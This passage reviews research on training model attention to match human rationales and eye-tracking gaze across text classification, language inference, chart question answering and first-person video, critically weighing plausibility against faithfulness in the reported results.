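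Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network and BERT, a pre-trained Transformer, with and without a cross-entropy loss on attention. In BERT, they supervised the last layer's attention from the [CLS] token, whose final vector is used to classify the text. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) later supervised just one head in an earlier layer of BERT, using squared error. In the table, token F1 measures how well the highest-attention words match the rationale. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate greater faithfulness.

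| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no attention loss | 62.1 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, attention loss | 62.9 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, no attention loss | 69.0 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, attention loss | 69.8 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, loss on one head (Eilertsen and colleagues) | 69.6 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

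Accuracy rose by less than one point in every case. For the recurrent network, attention matched the rationales much better, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got worse. For BERT, Mathew and colleagues' loss worsened all three explanation scores, including the match with human rationales, which it was meant to improve. Mathew and colleagues do not explain this result. They chose λ to get the best classification, not the best explanations. Their general finding that a higher λ improved plausibility does not fit BERT's scores in the main comparison.

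Supervising one head greatly improved plausibility and also improved sufficiency, but comprehensiveness was slightly lower than for ordinary BERT. This would make sense if the highlighted words were enough for the classifier but not necessary, for example in posts with several offensive words. The comparison is approximate because Eilertsen and colleagues took the ordinary BERT scores from the earlier paper, which used a different split of the data.

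A more informative comparison in HateXplain uses LIME, which explains the same networks' predictions without using their attention weights. If the attention loss had made the recurrent network rely more on the rationale words, LIME should have picked out more of them. LIME's token F1 for that network rose only from 0.386 to 0.407, while the score for attention rose by more than six times as much. For BERT, the LIME score fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452. Supervision seems to have changed the attention weights much more than it changed which words influenced the predictions.

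### Changing the weights without changing the evidence

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this directly in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They fine-tuned a Transformer on short film reviews from SST, with rationales derived from the sentiment labels of individual phrases. Some models had a loss on the average attention in the top layer, and others had one on attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers.

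They then measured how highly several explanation methods ranked the rationale words, including methods not used in training. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, trace each word's contribution through all the layers. The score, AUC, is the percentage chance that a random rationale word ranks above a random other word, so guessing gives 50. The table shows averages over 15 runs. In the "strict" versions, training had to keep the explanation loss close to its minimum.

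| Training | AUC, top-layer attention | AUC, rollout | AUC, ALTI | AUC, DecompX | F1 on SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Strict loss on top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Strict loss on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

The ordinary attention loss raised the score for top-layer attention by 43 points, but among the methods that trace information through the whole network, it left DecompX unchanged and raised ALTI by only 5.5. Even the strict version had little effect outside the top layer. Judging by the attention maps alone, the trained model would seem to rely mainly on rationale words. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such a loss can be "hacked", because the lower layers can still mix in other words.

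The strict loss on rollout did raise the scores of the other methods, so training can make a model rely more on rationale words. But it lowered F1 by about three points on SST and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on four other review datasets. For sentiment, words outside the rationale therefore seem to contain useful evidence, and a model that uses them is not necessarily making a mistake. These conclusions assume that the tracing methods are reasonably faithful themselves, but the methods work in different ways and largely agree.

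The ordinary attention loss still improved classification on the other collections, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Ferreira and colleagues found that this gain came partly from having fewer runs that generalised badly. Better accuracy on new data is therefore not evidence that a model has started to use the words people consider important.

The results on GFBF do not necessarily conflict with these. Zhong and colleagues trained a small network with one attention layer on little data, and the task often depended on a single verb. A pre-trained Transformer already classifies film reviews well, and its many layers can combine words before the supervised weights apply, so an attention loss is less likely to change how it reaches its answer.

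### Language inference and a control target

Some Transformer experiments suggest that supervision changed more than the supervised weights. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, because annotators used certain words more often for certain labels.

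Stacey and colleagues used 550,000 sentence pairs with human explanations to supervise BERT's attention. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the explanation is that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, so the target words are "dog", "swims" and "sleeping". The researchers combined such targets with words that annotators had highlighted, and applied a squared-error loss to the attention from the [CLS] token in the last layer. Supervising the three heads that benefited most worked better than supervising all 12.

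Over 25 runs, accuracy on the standard test set rose from 89.8% to 90.2%. It rose by 0.8 points on a harder subset where guessing from the hypothesis fails, and by 0.8 to 0.9 points on two test sets from another collection. The gain shrank to 0.1 points for DeBERTa, a stronger model. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a test set designed to fool models.

Stacey and colleagues also trained a model on shuffled targets, which put the same weights on random words. Its accuracy was 89.5% on the standard test set, lower than that of ordinary BERT, and it was also lower on the other sets they report. Regularisation alone therefore does not explain the gain, so the choice of words mattered. They shuffled the premise and hypothesis separately, which kept the division of weight between the two sentences, so more attention to the premise is not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

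The control does not show how specific the human information needs to be. With three supervised heads, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, and the share on determiners and punctuation fell from 29% to 14%. A target that simply favoured nouns and other uncommon words might have done much of this, as word frequency did in Barrett and colleagues' gaze experiment.

The unsupervised layer below also changed, with the premise and its separator receiving 55% of its attention, compared with 31% in the ordinary model. Together with the larger gain on the hard subset, this suggests that the model used the premise more. But Stacey and colleagues call the supervised weights "more interpretable" without testing whether they are faithful, by deleting words or by any other method. The new weights were much better at predicting which words annotators had highlighted, but this only shows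 that the weights are plausible.

### Across tasks and models

Most of these experiments cover one or two tasks, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applies an attention loss to 14 versions of six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech, argument detection and language inference. The experiments used BERT, ModernBERT and two small left-to-right models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with three runs for each combination.

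The average F1 score improved on 6 of the 14 task versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, but many of these improvements were within the variation between runs. Kamp and colleagues counted 83% of BERT's improvements as consistent, compared with 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, or about ten of the 56 combinations of model and task version. BERT improved most at detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, with a relative F1 gain of 14%. ModernBERT had a relative gain of 22% on hate speech, but it started from a score of only 0.50, compared with 0.66 for BERT.

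Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relation between rationales' sufficiency scores and how much the rationales helped, although they had expected those with good scores to help most. A model may already use the words in a sufficient rationale, in which case it has little to learn from them. Rationales can also steer a model away from shortcuts that happen to work on the test data.

They also checked whether supervision taught BERT and Pythia to rely on the rationales. If it had, removing all the other words should have changed the models' predictions less than before. Instead, the sufficiency scores moved further from zero or varied more. This is further evidence that an attention loss does not reliably make a model base its answer on the words in the target, although it does not measure the faithfulness of the attention weights.

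The hate speech results also bear on Zhong and colleagues' advice to keep rationales concise. Kamp and colleagues compared a target containing every word that any annotator marked with one containing only the words that all of them marked. The longer target gave equal or better results for all four models, so the disputed words seem to contain useful information, at least for accuracy. The comparison did not test whether shorter rationales make attention more faithful.

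Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, changed the content of the rationales instead of their length. Experts marked the words that expressed a moral judgment, such as an accusation of cheating or betrayal, in 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments. Vargas and colleagues then applied the method of Eilertsen and colleagues to the last layer of two models, the Portuguese BERTimbau and the multilingual mBERT. The two tasks were detecting hate speech and identifying the moral categories. Each cell in the table gives the score without supervision, then with it.

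| Task and model | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERTimbau | 90.3 → 91.1 | 0.846 → 0.896 | 0.173 → 0.153 | 0.066 → 0.043 |
| Hate speech, mBERT | 53.4 → 54.1 | 0.883 → 0.895 | 0.011 → 0.024 | 0.138 → 0.138 |
| Moral categories, BERTimbau | 72.0 → 72.3 | 0.725 → 0.966 | 0.845 → 0.906 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Moral categories, mBERT | 27.0 → 21.1 | 0.966 → 0.966 | 0.642 → 0.630 | 0.085 → 0.100 |

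Vargas and colleagues conclude that their method makes explanations both more plausible and more faithful. Their evidence for plausibility is stronger, although one plausibility score did not change. On faithfulness, comprehensiveness rose in two comparisons and fell in two. Sufficiency improved clearly only for BERTimbau on hate speech, where comprehensiveness fell. Vargas and colleagues describe those explanations as more concise, but lower comprehensiveness counts against faithfulness.

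The paper reports BERTimbau's accuracy gain on hate speech as 0.85 points in the table, or about six of the 700 test comments, but as 0.04 in the text. The plausibility scores are also hard to interpret. Without attention supervision, mBERT detected hate speech barely better than guessing, yet its attention matched the human rationales better than that of BERTimbau, which was right 90% of the time.

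## Gaze and pre-trained text models, from 2020

Pre-trained Transformers such as BERT learn a great deal about words before fine-tuning. This weakens the case for gaze supervision, since much of what the recurrent classifiers of Barrett and colleagues learned from gaze could also be learned from word frequency. Most researchers have therefore only measured how closely the attention of pre-trained models already resembles gaze, and few have trained it to match gaze.

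### How much attention already resembles gaze

In a second 2020 study, Sood and colleagues compared human gaze with the attention of XLNet, a successor to BERT, on questions about film plots. *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports that XLNet's last layer showed no significant correlation with gaze.

Bensemann and colleagues found much closer agreement when they tested 31 versions of 11 Transformers on six collections of English eye-tracking data. They averaged the attention each word received over all heads and all attending words, then divided it by the sentence total. They also divided each word's reading time by the sentence total, and compared the two measures using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The first layer agreed best in two thirds of cases. In the version of BERT that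 ignores capital letters, the first layer's correlation with gaze was 0.82 on the GECO novel and 0.72 on ZuCo's normal reading, but only 0.32 when ZuCo's participants were searching for a particular relation.

Dividing by the sentence total probably inflates these figures. In a five-word sentence, the average word gets a fifth of both the reading time and the attention, and in a 20-word sentence it gets a twentieth of each. Bensemann and colleagues pooled the words of a whole text before computing the correlation. Words from short sentences therefore rank high on both measures, even if attention and gaze are unrelated within every sentence. The researchers removed one-word sentences for this reason but kept the other short ones. When they divided by the paragraph total instead, many of the correlations became much weaker. XLNet's last layer had correlated with Sood and colleagues' data at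 0.43 and 0.33, but neither result remained significant.

Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the choice of layer and to how each group combined the pieces of split words. But the XLNet check used the last layer both times, so changing the divisor was enough to remove the correlation. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a correlation within each sentence and averaging the results. They measured a word's importance by the size of its gradient instead of its attention, and BERT's correlation still reached 0.61 on film reviews. The resemblance is therefore not just an effect of sentence length. Word length may still contribute, because they added up the gradients of the pieces into which a model splits long or rare words, and people also look longer at such words.

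A model does not need gaze-like attention to perform well. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and generally does better on standard tests, but its first-layer attention correlated less with gaze than BERT's did in all nine comparisons by Bensemann and colleagues. Within a model family, size made no significant difference to the correlation.

The last layer, which many supervision experiments train, resembles gaze much less. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared the last layer's average attention with attention flow, which covers all the layers. Attention flow treats the model as a network of pipes, with each attention weight setting one pipe's capacity. A word's importance is the largest amount that can flow from it to the top layer. The table shows correlations with gaze on 48 sentences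 that ZuCo's participants read both normally and while searching for a relation.

| Compared with gaze | Normal reading | Searching for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Word frequency | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader simulator | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Word frequency alone came fairly close to BERT on these sentences, and on ZuCo's film reviews both frequency and the E-Z Reader simulator did better than any of the Transformers. On those reviews, attention flow's correlation with gaze was only 0.16 each for nouns and verbs, and 0.12 for proper nouns. Much of the overall agreement therefore seems to come from separating content words from function words, and these models seem poor at predicting which of two nouns a reader will look at longer.

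### Decoders and fine-tuning

Most of this work used encoders such as BERT, in which every word can attend to every other. Current language models are mostly decoders, which process text from left to right. *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025) tested the decoder Llama 3.1-8B on ZuCo. For normal reading, attention in its best layer had a correlation of 0.40 with gaze, compared with 0.69 for BERT's first layer. The gap was wider for gradients (0.27 against 0.68) and for attention flow (−0.11 against 0.74).

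Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that BERT's training, which uses the context on both sides of a word, is closer to reading for comprehension than next-word prediction is. They acknowledge that Llama is also about 70 times larger than BERT, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of model type from that of size. The measure itself may also disadvantage decoders. Each word in a decoder can attend only to itself and the words before it, so early words receive attention from more words, and averages favour them whatever they mean. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected for this in attention flow but apparently not in the ordinary attention weights.

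Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right is not the main obstacle. Using gradients, they obtained correlations of 0.55 on film reviews and 0.52 on relation search for GPT-2 large, a decoder. These were close to BERT's 0.61 and 0.53 and higher than RoBERTa's 0.47 and 0.42.

Mouratidi and Poesio also tested whether simple properties of words account for the resemblance between attention and gaze. They predicted gaze from word length, frequency, surprisal and whether a word is a function word, then added a model's attention as a predictor. BERT's attention improved the predictions in every condition, as did Llama's ordinary attention weights, so attention contains some information about reading that these word properties lack. With BERT's attention flow added, the predictions explained about half of the variance in gaze.

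Fine-tuning a model for the task the readers performed did not reliably make its attention more like their gaze. Brandl and colleagues found no significant change in BERT. Kozlova, Akhmetgareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Attention vs Human Attention in Anaphora Resolution*, likewise found little change in six models on Russian sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, however, fine-tuning raised the correlation between gradients and gaze, for example from 0.40 to 0.49 for the small GPT-2 on film reviews. A gradient depends directly on the output that fine-tuning trains, whereas attention in the early layers may hardly change.

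These results make it hard to choose which layer to supervise. A gaze loss on the first layer trains the model toward a pattern that is largely there already. On the last layer the pattern would be new, but by then each position's vector contains information from many other words, so matching a reader's gaze on the word at that position means less.

### Whether readers look at the words a model needs

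Brandl and colleagues also tested whether gaze identifies the words that a fine-tuned BERT needs. They gave the model only the word with the highest importance score, then added the others one at a time in descending order of score, tracking the probability of the correct label. A good ranking should raise this probability quickly. They compared rankings based on gaze, attention flow, the E-Z Reader simulator, word frequency (rarest first), and relevance scores from two small networks they trained on the task from scratch.

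The small networks' scores worked best on both tasks. For sentiment, human gaze did about as well as E-Z Reader, which does not account for the reader's goal. For relation extraction, gaze did better than every ranking except those from the small networks. This fits the readers' task, since they had been told which relation to look for and the relevant words were often names. Gaze recorded during the same task may therefore be a more useful target than gaze from ordinary reading, although ZuCo has only 407 sentences recorded this way.

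Adding the rarest words first worked worse than adding words at random. Yet in Barrett and colleagues' recurrent classifiers, supervising attention with word frequency gave over half of the average gain that gaze gave. If rare words are not usually the ones a classifier needs, the frequency target probably helped by regularising the network or moving attention away from function words, rather than by directing attention to the evidence. The comparison is indirect because the tasks and networks differed.

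Brandl and colleagues conclude that attention concentrated on a few words is more faithful than attention spread over many. Their experiment cannot isolate this effect, because the small networks' scores were more concentrated but also came from a different explanation method, and the networks were trained specifically for the task. The test also tracked the correct label, not the label BERT would have chosen, so it partly measures which words are useful for the task in general. None of the models had been trained on gaze, so the results do not show whether gaze supervision makes attention more faithful.

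### Gaze in place of rationales

Gaze could also replace human rationales as a standard for judging explanations. Marking rationales takes extra work, and the results depend on the instructions, whereas readers produce gaze data by doing the task itself. An ordinary webcam can record it cheaply. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested this with 196 people who searched English, Spanish or German texts for answers to questions. The texts averaged 80 to 97 words, and the rationale was the answer itself, usually two or three words.

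The researchers first checked whether people looked longer at the answer than at the rest of the text. Gaze had an AUC, the score Ferreira and colleagues also used, of around 60% for English and Spanish and 70% for German, where guessing gives 50%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output score back through the layers to the input words, identified the answer more clearly, with scores of 67% to 96%. Readers also have to look at other words to find the answer, and their gaze marked it less clearly the later it came in the text.

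They then ranked five explanation methods by agreement with gaze and again by agreement with rationales, for four multilingual models in each language. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 cases, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.97. A correlation of 0.52 between two rankings of five methods would not be significant, so the test presumably used more data points, such as repeated training runs. If so, the points were not independent and the significance is overstated.

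First-layer attention tended to rank higher when judged against gaze than against rationales. This is a serious problem for gaze as a standard, because first-layer attention resembles reading in general, whatever the question, and a researcher who used only gaze might prefer first-layer attention for that reason. Data quality was also a limitation, as the webcam tracker's accuracy ranged from 11% to 70% across ten people, even with the same laptop and lighting. It averaged 20% for those with glasses and 54% for those without.

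Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze cannot yet fully replace good rationales but is useful where collecting them is impractical. Comparisons with gaze or rationales measure plausibility, since neither shows what a model relied on. Gaze would also be a poor test of attention trained on gaze, because a good score would only confirm that the training had worked. As a training target, gaze with an AUC of about 60% would direct much of the attention to words outside the answer.

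### Training BERT's attention on gaze

In *Relation Classification with Cognitive Attention Supervision*, McGuire and Tomuro (2021) trained BERT to identify relations such as a person's employer or birthplace. Their data were 566 phrases from 300 ZuCo sentences. They treated the [CLS] token's attention as equivalent to a reader's, so they applied the attention loss to that token's weights in the last layer, averaged over the 12 heads.

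To make a target, they divided each word's total reading time by the longest time in the phrase and applied a softmax:

zⱼ = timeⱼ / longest time

tⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The training loss was the classification loss plus the KL divergence between this target and the attention. If readers spend 600, 300 and 0 ms on three words, the target is about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), whereas dividing each time by the total would give (0.67, 0.33, 0). Because z lies between 0 and 1, the word that people read longest has at most about 2.7 times the weight of a word they skipped. In a longer phrase, the target weights are close to equal.

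McGuire and Tomuro also trained models on EEG recordings and on random control targets. For the gaze control, they replaced each reading time with a random number between the lowest and highest values in ZuCo. The table gives averages over four runs. The overlap scores compare the words with the highest attention to those that people read longest. The scores also depend on how much weight the model gives the shared words, so they are not simple percentages of matching words.

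| Attention target | Accuracy | Overlap with gaze, top word | Overlap with gaze, top four words | KL divergence from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 3.5 | 17.4 | 0.44 |
| Gaze | 0.87 | 26.1 | 48.6 | 0.04 |
| Random gaze values | 0.85 | 6.8 | 33.8 | 0.05 |
| EEG | 0.86 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 0.07 |
| Random EEG values | 0.86 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 0.07 |
| Gaze and EEG | 0.86 | 18.5 | 41.4 | 0.05 |
| Random values for both | 0.87 | 8.1 | 36.9 | 0.06 |

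Gaze supervision did not improve accuracy, and no model differed significantly from ordinary BERT. The test set has only 57 phrases, so each phrase changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The two-point gap between gaze and random targets amounts to about one phrase.

The divergence scores are a misleading measure of how much the model learned from gaze. Random targets reduced the divergence almost as much as real ones because the targets are so flat. If the values of z were spread evenly between 0 and 1, equal attention would have a divergence of 0.04 to 0.05, about the same as the models trained on gaze or random gaze values. Most of the fall from 0.44 therefore probably comes from spreading attention more evenly, which the model would learn from any similarly flat target.

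The overlap scores are better evidence that the model learned where people look. For the top word, overlap rose by 22.6 points with real gaze data but only 3.3 with random values. For the top four words, random values produced about half the gain. Some of the remaining gain may come from memorisation, because McGuire and Tomuro split the data by phrase, and one sentence can supply several phrases with the same gaze recordings. They do not mention keeping phrases from the same sentence in the same split, so the model may have seen the gaze data for some test phrases during training.

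McGuire and Tomuro also argue that supervised models more often corrected the mistakes of ordinary BERT. They report that gaze supervision fixed 7% of these mistakes, compared with 3% for random gaze values. Ordinary BERT made about seven mistakes on the test set, so gaze supervision fixed an average of about half a mistake per run. Supervision with targets based on both gaze and EEG fixed 11%, whether the values were real or random.

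Ordinary BERT and the gaze-trained model shared about four fifths of their errors, even though their attention was very different. This suggests that the last layer's [CLS] attention had little influence on many of the predictions. By that layer, the [CLS] vector has collected information from the whole phrase, and the residual connection carries it forward regardless of what the last layer attends to.

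### Gaze losses for sarcasm and pronouns

Bensemann and colleagues trained BERT to detect sarcasm while supervising attention in its first layer, where it already resembled gaze. The gaze target came from a single reader, chosen for having the highest accuracy on the task. With 693 training examples, the gaze loss significantly lowered accuracy when the model had no pre-training. With pre-training, average accuracy was still slightly lower, but the difference was not significant. With only 70 examples, where regularisation should help most, gaze supervision made no significant difference over 50 runs.

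Using one reader's gaze may have made the target noisier than necessary. In Wu and colleagues' sentiment data, BERT's gradients correlated at 0.61 with gaze averaged over all the readers, but at only 0.41 on average with individual readers' gaze. The individual correlations were not clearly related to how well people did the task, so there is little reason to expect the most accurate reader to provide the best target.

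Kozlova and colleagues used more readers and a task that should suit supervision. They recorded 100 Russian speakers deciding which noun a pronoun referred to. In one example, Carl comes to help Bob, who has collapsed, and the reader must work out which of them was "very concerned". The majority answer was right 98% of the time. Without the gaze loss, the models scored between 52.7% and 58.5% on a separate test where guessing gives 50%, so they had plenty of room to improve.

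The researchers added a cross-entropy loss on attention with λ set to 0.05. They varied the layer and used fixation counts, gaze duration or total reading time as the target. They supervised the average attention of all tokens or only that of the pronoun, and started from models with or without earlier training on the task. Of the 183 scores with gaze supervision in their results table, 91 are higher than the corresponding score without it, 66 are lower and 26 are the same.

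Some differences are large. The score of one version of the Russian model ruT5 rose from 52.7% to 63.5%, and that of another fell from 55.8% to 48.1%. But with 260 test examples, the sampling error of each score is about three percentage points, and the best of 183 results will look impressive even if gaze has no effect. Kozlova and colleagues highlight improvements in two models but find no consistent trend across the measures of gaze. They did not test a random target as a control, so even a consistent gain would not have shown that the human data mattered.

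Yin and colleagues had more success with pronouns in translation, where they trained attention on context words that translators had highlighted. The highlights covered only the words that helped choose the right pronoun, while gaze covers the whole sentence and much of it reflects word length and difficulty. A model can therefore match the gaze target fairly well without learning which noun the pronoun refers to. The translation model also had far more training data, whereas Kozlova and colleagues trained on gaze from only 148 different sentences.

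### Adding gaze to the attention scores

Zhang and Hollenstein did not use an attention loss. They added gaze values directly to the attention scores before the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M) V

Here M, the paper's "mask", contains the gaze values. A positive value raises a word's attention, but the model can counteract it by learning a lower score, and nothing penalises the model for attending to other words. Unlike an attention loss, this method needs recorded or predicted gaze for every new text.

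The experiments used BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative that uses the same parameters in every layer, to find the answer to a question in a text. The gaze measures were first fixation duration and total reading time, each with three ways of scaling the differences between words. With recorded gaze, average accuracy over five runs rose from 81.6% to 82.9% for ALBERT and from 77.9% to 78.7% for BERT. Accuracy also varied more between runs, with the standard deviation rising from 1.2 to 1.6 points for ALBERT and from 1.0 to 2.1 for BERT. With gaze predicted by another model, both gained only 0.4 points, and their accuracy varied slightly less.

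These gains are probably overstated, because Zhang and Hollenstein report only the best of the six masks for each model. Judging by the variation between ordinary runs, the best of six averages would be expected to exceed the true mean by about 0.7 points for ALBERT and 0.6 for BERT even if no mask had any effect, which is more than half of each gain with recorded gaze. They included no random mask for comparison.

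It is also unclear how much the masks changed the attention. In a pilot experiment with ALBERT, Zhang and Hollenstein tried six scales, each a tenth of the previous one. The largest reduced accuracy to 2%, and the second smallest gave the best result, 81%. The scale seems to multiply the gaze values. If so, the additions at that setting were at most a few thousandths, which changes a word's attention weight by less than 1% in each layer. At the smallest scale, where the mask should do almost nothing, accuracy fell to 75%. This drop looks like variation between runs and is several times larger than the gains from gaze.

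The paper also reports an increase in "comprehensiveness", which here means the share of questions for which the model's output contains the whole correct answer. In tests of faithfulness, the term refers to how much predictions change when words are deleted, which Zhang and Hollenstein did not measure.

### Code models, reward models and faithfulness

Recent work has applied gaze to larger generative models, mostly without supervising attention directly. EyeMulator (2025), a method for training models that write code, uses programmers' eye movements to give some tokens more weight in the ordinary training loss. This may change the model's attention, but the loss does not compare attention with gaze. GazeReward (2024) applies gaze to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. It predicts how people would read an answer and combines the predictions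 with the word vectors at the model's input. Neither method supervises attention, so their gains are not evidence about supervised attention.

None of the gaze-supervision studies described here deleted words or changed the attention weights to test whether the trained attention was faithful. McGuire and Tomuro leave the question to future work, and suggest that attention-based explanations could be made to match auditors' expectations. That would make the explanations more plausible, but an auditor also needs to know when a model has done something unexpected.

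Another problem with using gaze as a target for explanations is that a good film-review classifier's attention can't both match gaze closely and show faithfully how the classifier reaches its decisions. If it did both, the classifier would be relying on words roughly in proportion to how long people read them, which a good classifier should not do.

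## Gaze losses in models that process images or control robots

In *Supervising Neural Attention Models for Video Captioning by Human Gaze Data* (2017), Yu, Choi and colleagues used gaze to train a video captioning network, a year before Barrett and colleagues trained text classifiers on it. Yu and colleagues collected film clips, written descriptions and recordings of where people looked. An earlier image captioner, described in *Seeing with Humans* (2016), took gaze as an input, whereas they used it to supervise the attention weights over the image.

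Gaze supervision improved several captioning methods, according to both automatic comparisons with human descriptions and crowd workers. The network also predicted human gaze better than earlier systems. These evaluations measured caption quality and how closely attention matched gaze, but not whether a caption depended on the regions with high attention.

Gaze may be a better training target for images than for text, where it largely reflects word length and rarity. In a picture or a room, people can ignore most of what is in view, and they tend to look at an object just before they use it.

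Researchers returned to attention supervision with vision-language models, which cut an image into small patches and process them together with the words of a question. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that these models often give large attention weights to irrelevant patches and rely too little on the image. Attention supervision had already helped with a similar problem, translating ambiguous pronouns.

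### Questions about charts

Salamatian and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 students as they answered yes-or-no questions about charts. For each question, they added up the fixation time at every pixel, took the logarithm to reduce large differences, and blurred the result, since people also see what lies around the point they fixate. This gave 4,638 gaze maps for 1,620 charts.

Salamatian and colleagues also had to reduce the model's attention to a single map, because a vision-language model has a weight for every combination of layer, head, text token and image patch. They took the first few layers, where earlier work had found most of the exchange between text and image, and averaged the weights over layers, heads and text tokens. They then scaled the resulting grid of patches to the size of the chart. Because the loss applies only to this average, individual heads and all later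 layers can still attend elsewhere.

With G as the gaze map, A as the attention map and N as the number of pixels, the attention loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (Gᵢ − Aᵢ)², where wᵢ = 1 / (1.1 − Gᵢ)

If the gaze map runs from 0 to 1, which seems likely given the constant 1.1, errors have a weight of 10 on the most-viewed pixel and about 0.9 on an unviewed pixel. The task loss and the attention loss counted equally. The table compares fine-tuning with and without the attention loss, averaged over three runs. The correlation is between attention and gaze.

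| Model | Accuracy, without → with | Correlation with gaze, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.6 → 63.8 | −0.05 → 0.39 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.9 → 65.5 | −0.03 → 0.40 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.4 → 67.9 | −0.02 → 0.42 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.5 → 72.7 | 0.09 → 0.44 |

The largest gain, 2.56 points, is about 24 of the 922 held-out questions. It grew to 3.86 points when the same model trained on a quarter of the data, which fits the pattern from translation. ChartGemma, which had already trained on more than 120,000 charts, gained almost nothing, although its attention changed about as much as the other models' did.

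The gain depended on the type of loss. TinyLLaVA scored 62.4% with KL divergence, slightly below the model with no attention loss, and two other losses did even worse. The main experiments lack a control target, such as gaze maps from other charts, so regularisation could explain some of the gain.

Salamatian and colleagues call the trained attention more interpretable because it matches gaze better on three similarity measures and looks more sensible in example heatmaps. Both are evidence of plausibility. They also report that closer matches went with higher accuracy, but in one of their experiments, blurring the gaze maps twice as much raised TinyLLaVA's correlation with gaze from 0.39 to 0.49 and lowered its accuracy to 61.5%, below that of the model without the gaze loss.

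They went further than most gaze studies by hiding parts of the charts from InternVL2-8B. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost.

| Change to the chart | Loss of accuracy without gaze training | Loss of accuracy with gaze training |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the regions people viewed | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Mask the regions people viewed | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Blur the other regions | 1.3 | 1.1 |
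| Mask the other regions | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Both models scored about 60% with the viewed regions masked, so the gaze-trained model's advantage seems to depend on information in those regions. This suggests that supervision changed more than the heatmap. The evidence that it shifted the model's reliance towards those regions is mixed. The blurring results support such a shift, but masking the other regions also hurt the gaze-trained model more than the other model, so it may just be more sensitive to missing parts.

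The experiment also does not test whether the attention map is faithful, because Salamatian and colleagues chose what to hide based on where people had looked rather than where the model's attention was highest.

### First-person video

In first-person video, the wearer of a head-mounted camera often looks at an object before reaching for it. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding*, used about 33 hours of such video with gaze recordings to train a model that describes what will happen in the next two seconds. They added attention blocks in which the queries come from images with the gaze marked on them, while the keys and values come from the plain images. The loss is

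L = L_task + λ · KL(A ‖ H)

where A is the attention over patches and H the share of gaze on each patch. Unlike most gaze losses, this one puts the attention first, so the program presumably adds a small constant to the gaze map to avoid dividing by zero.

The score below measures how close the model's description is in meaning to a reference description, which GPT-4V had written from the real frames.

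| Version | Gaze marked at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | no | 0.653 |
| Ordinary model with an extra self-attention block | no | 0.670 |
| Gaze blocks, λ = 0 | yes | 0.632 |
| Gaze blocks and loss | no | 0.751 |
| Gaze blocks and loss | predicted gaze | 0.770 |
| Gaze blocks and loss | yes | 0.783 |

The headline gain of 13 points compares the first and last rows, so it includes the benefit of knowing where the person is looking at test time. Without that information, the gain is still almost 10 points. The loss appears to have been essential, because marking the gaze in the images did not help the added blocks without it (third row). Pani and Yang did not try a target that favours the middle of the frame, which would have been a useful control because they observe that important events in such videos often happen near the centre.

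When the model described the current activity from a single image, the best of three values of λ raised the score only from 0.690 to 0.702, and the other two lowered it. Gaze probably helps more with prediction because it reveals what a person intends to do, while the current activity is already visible.

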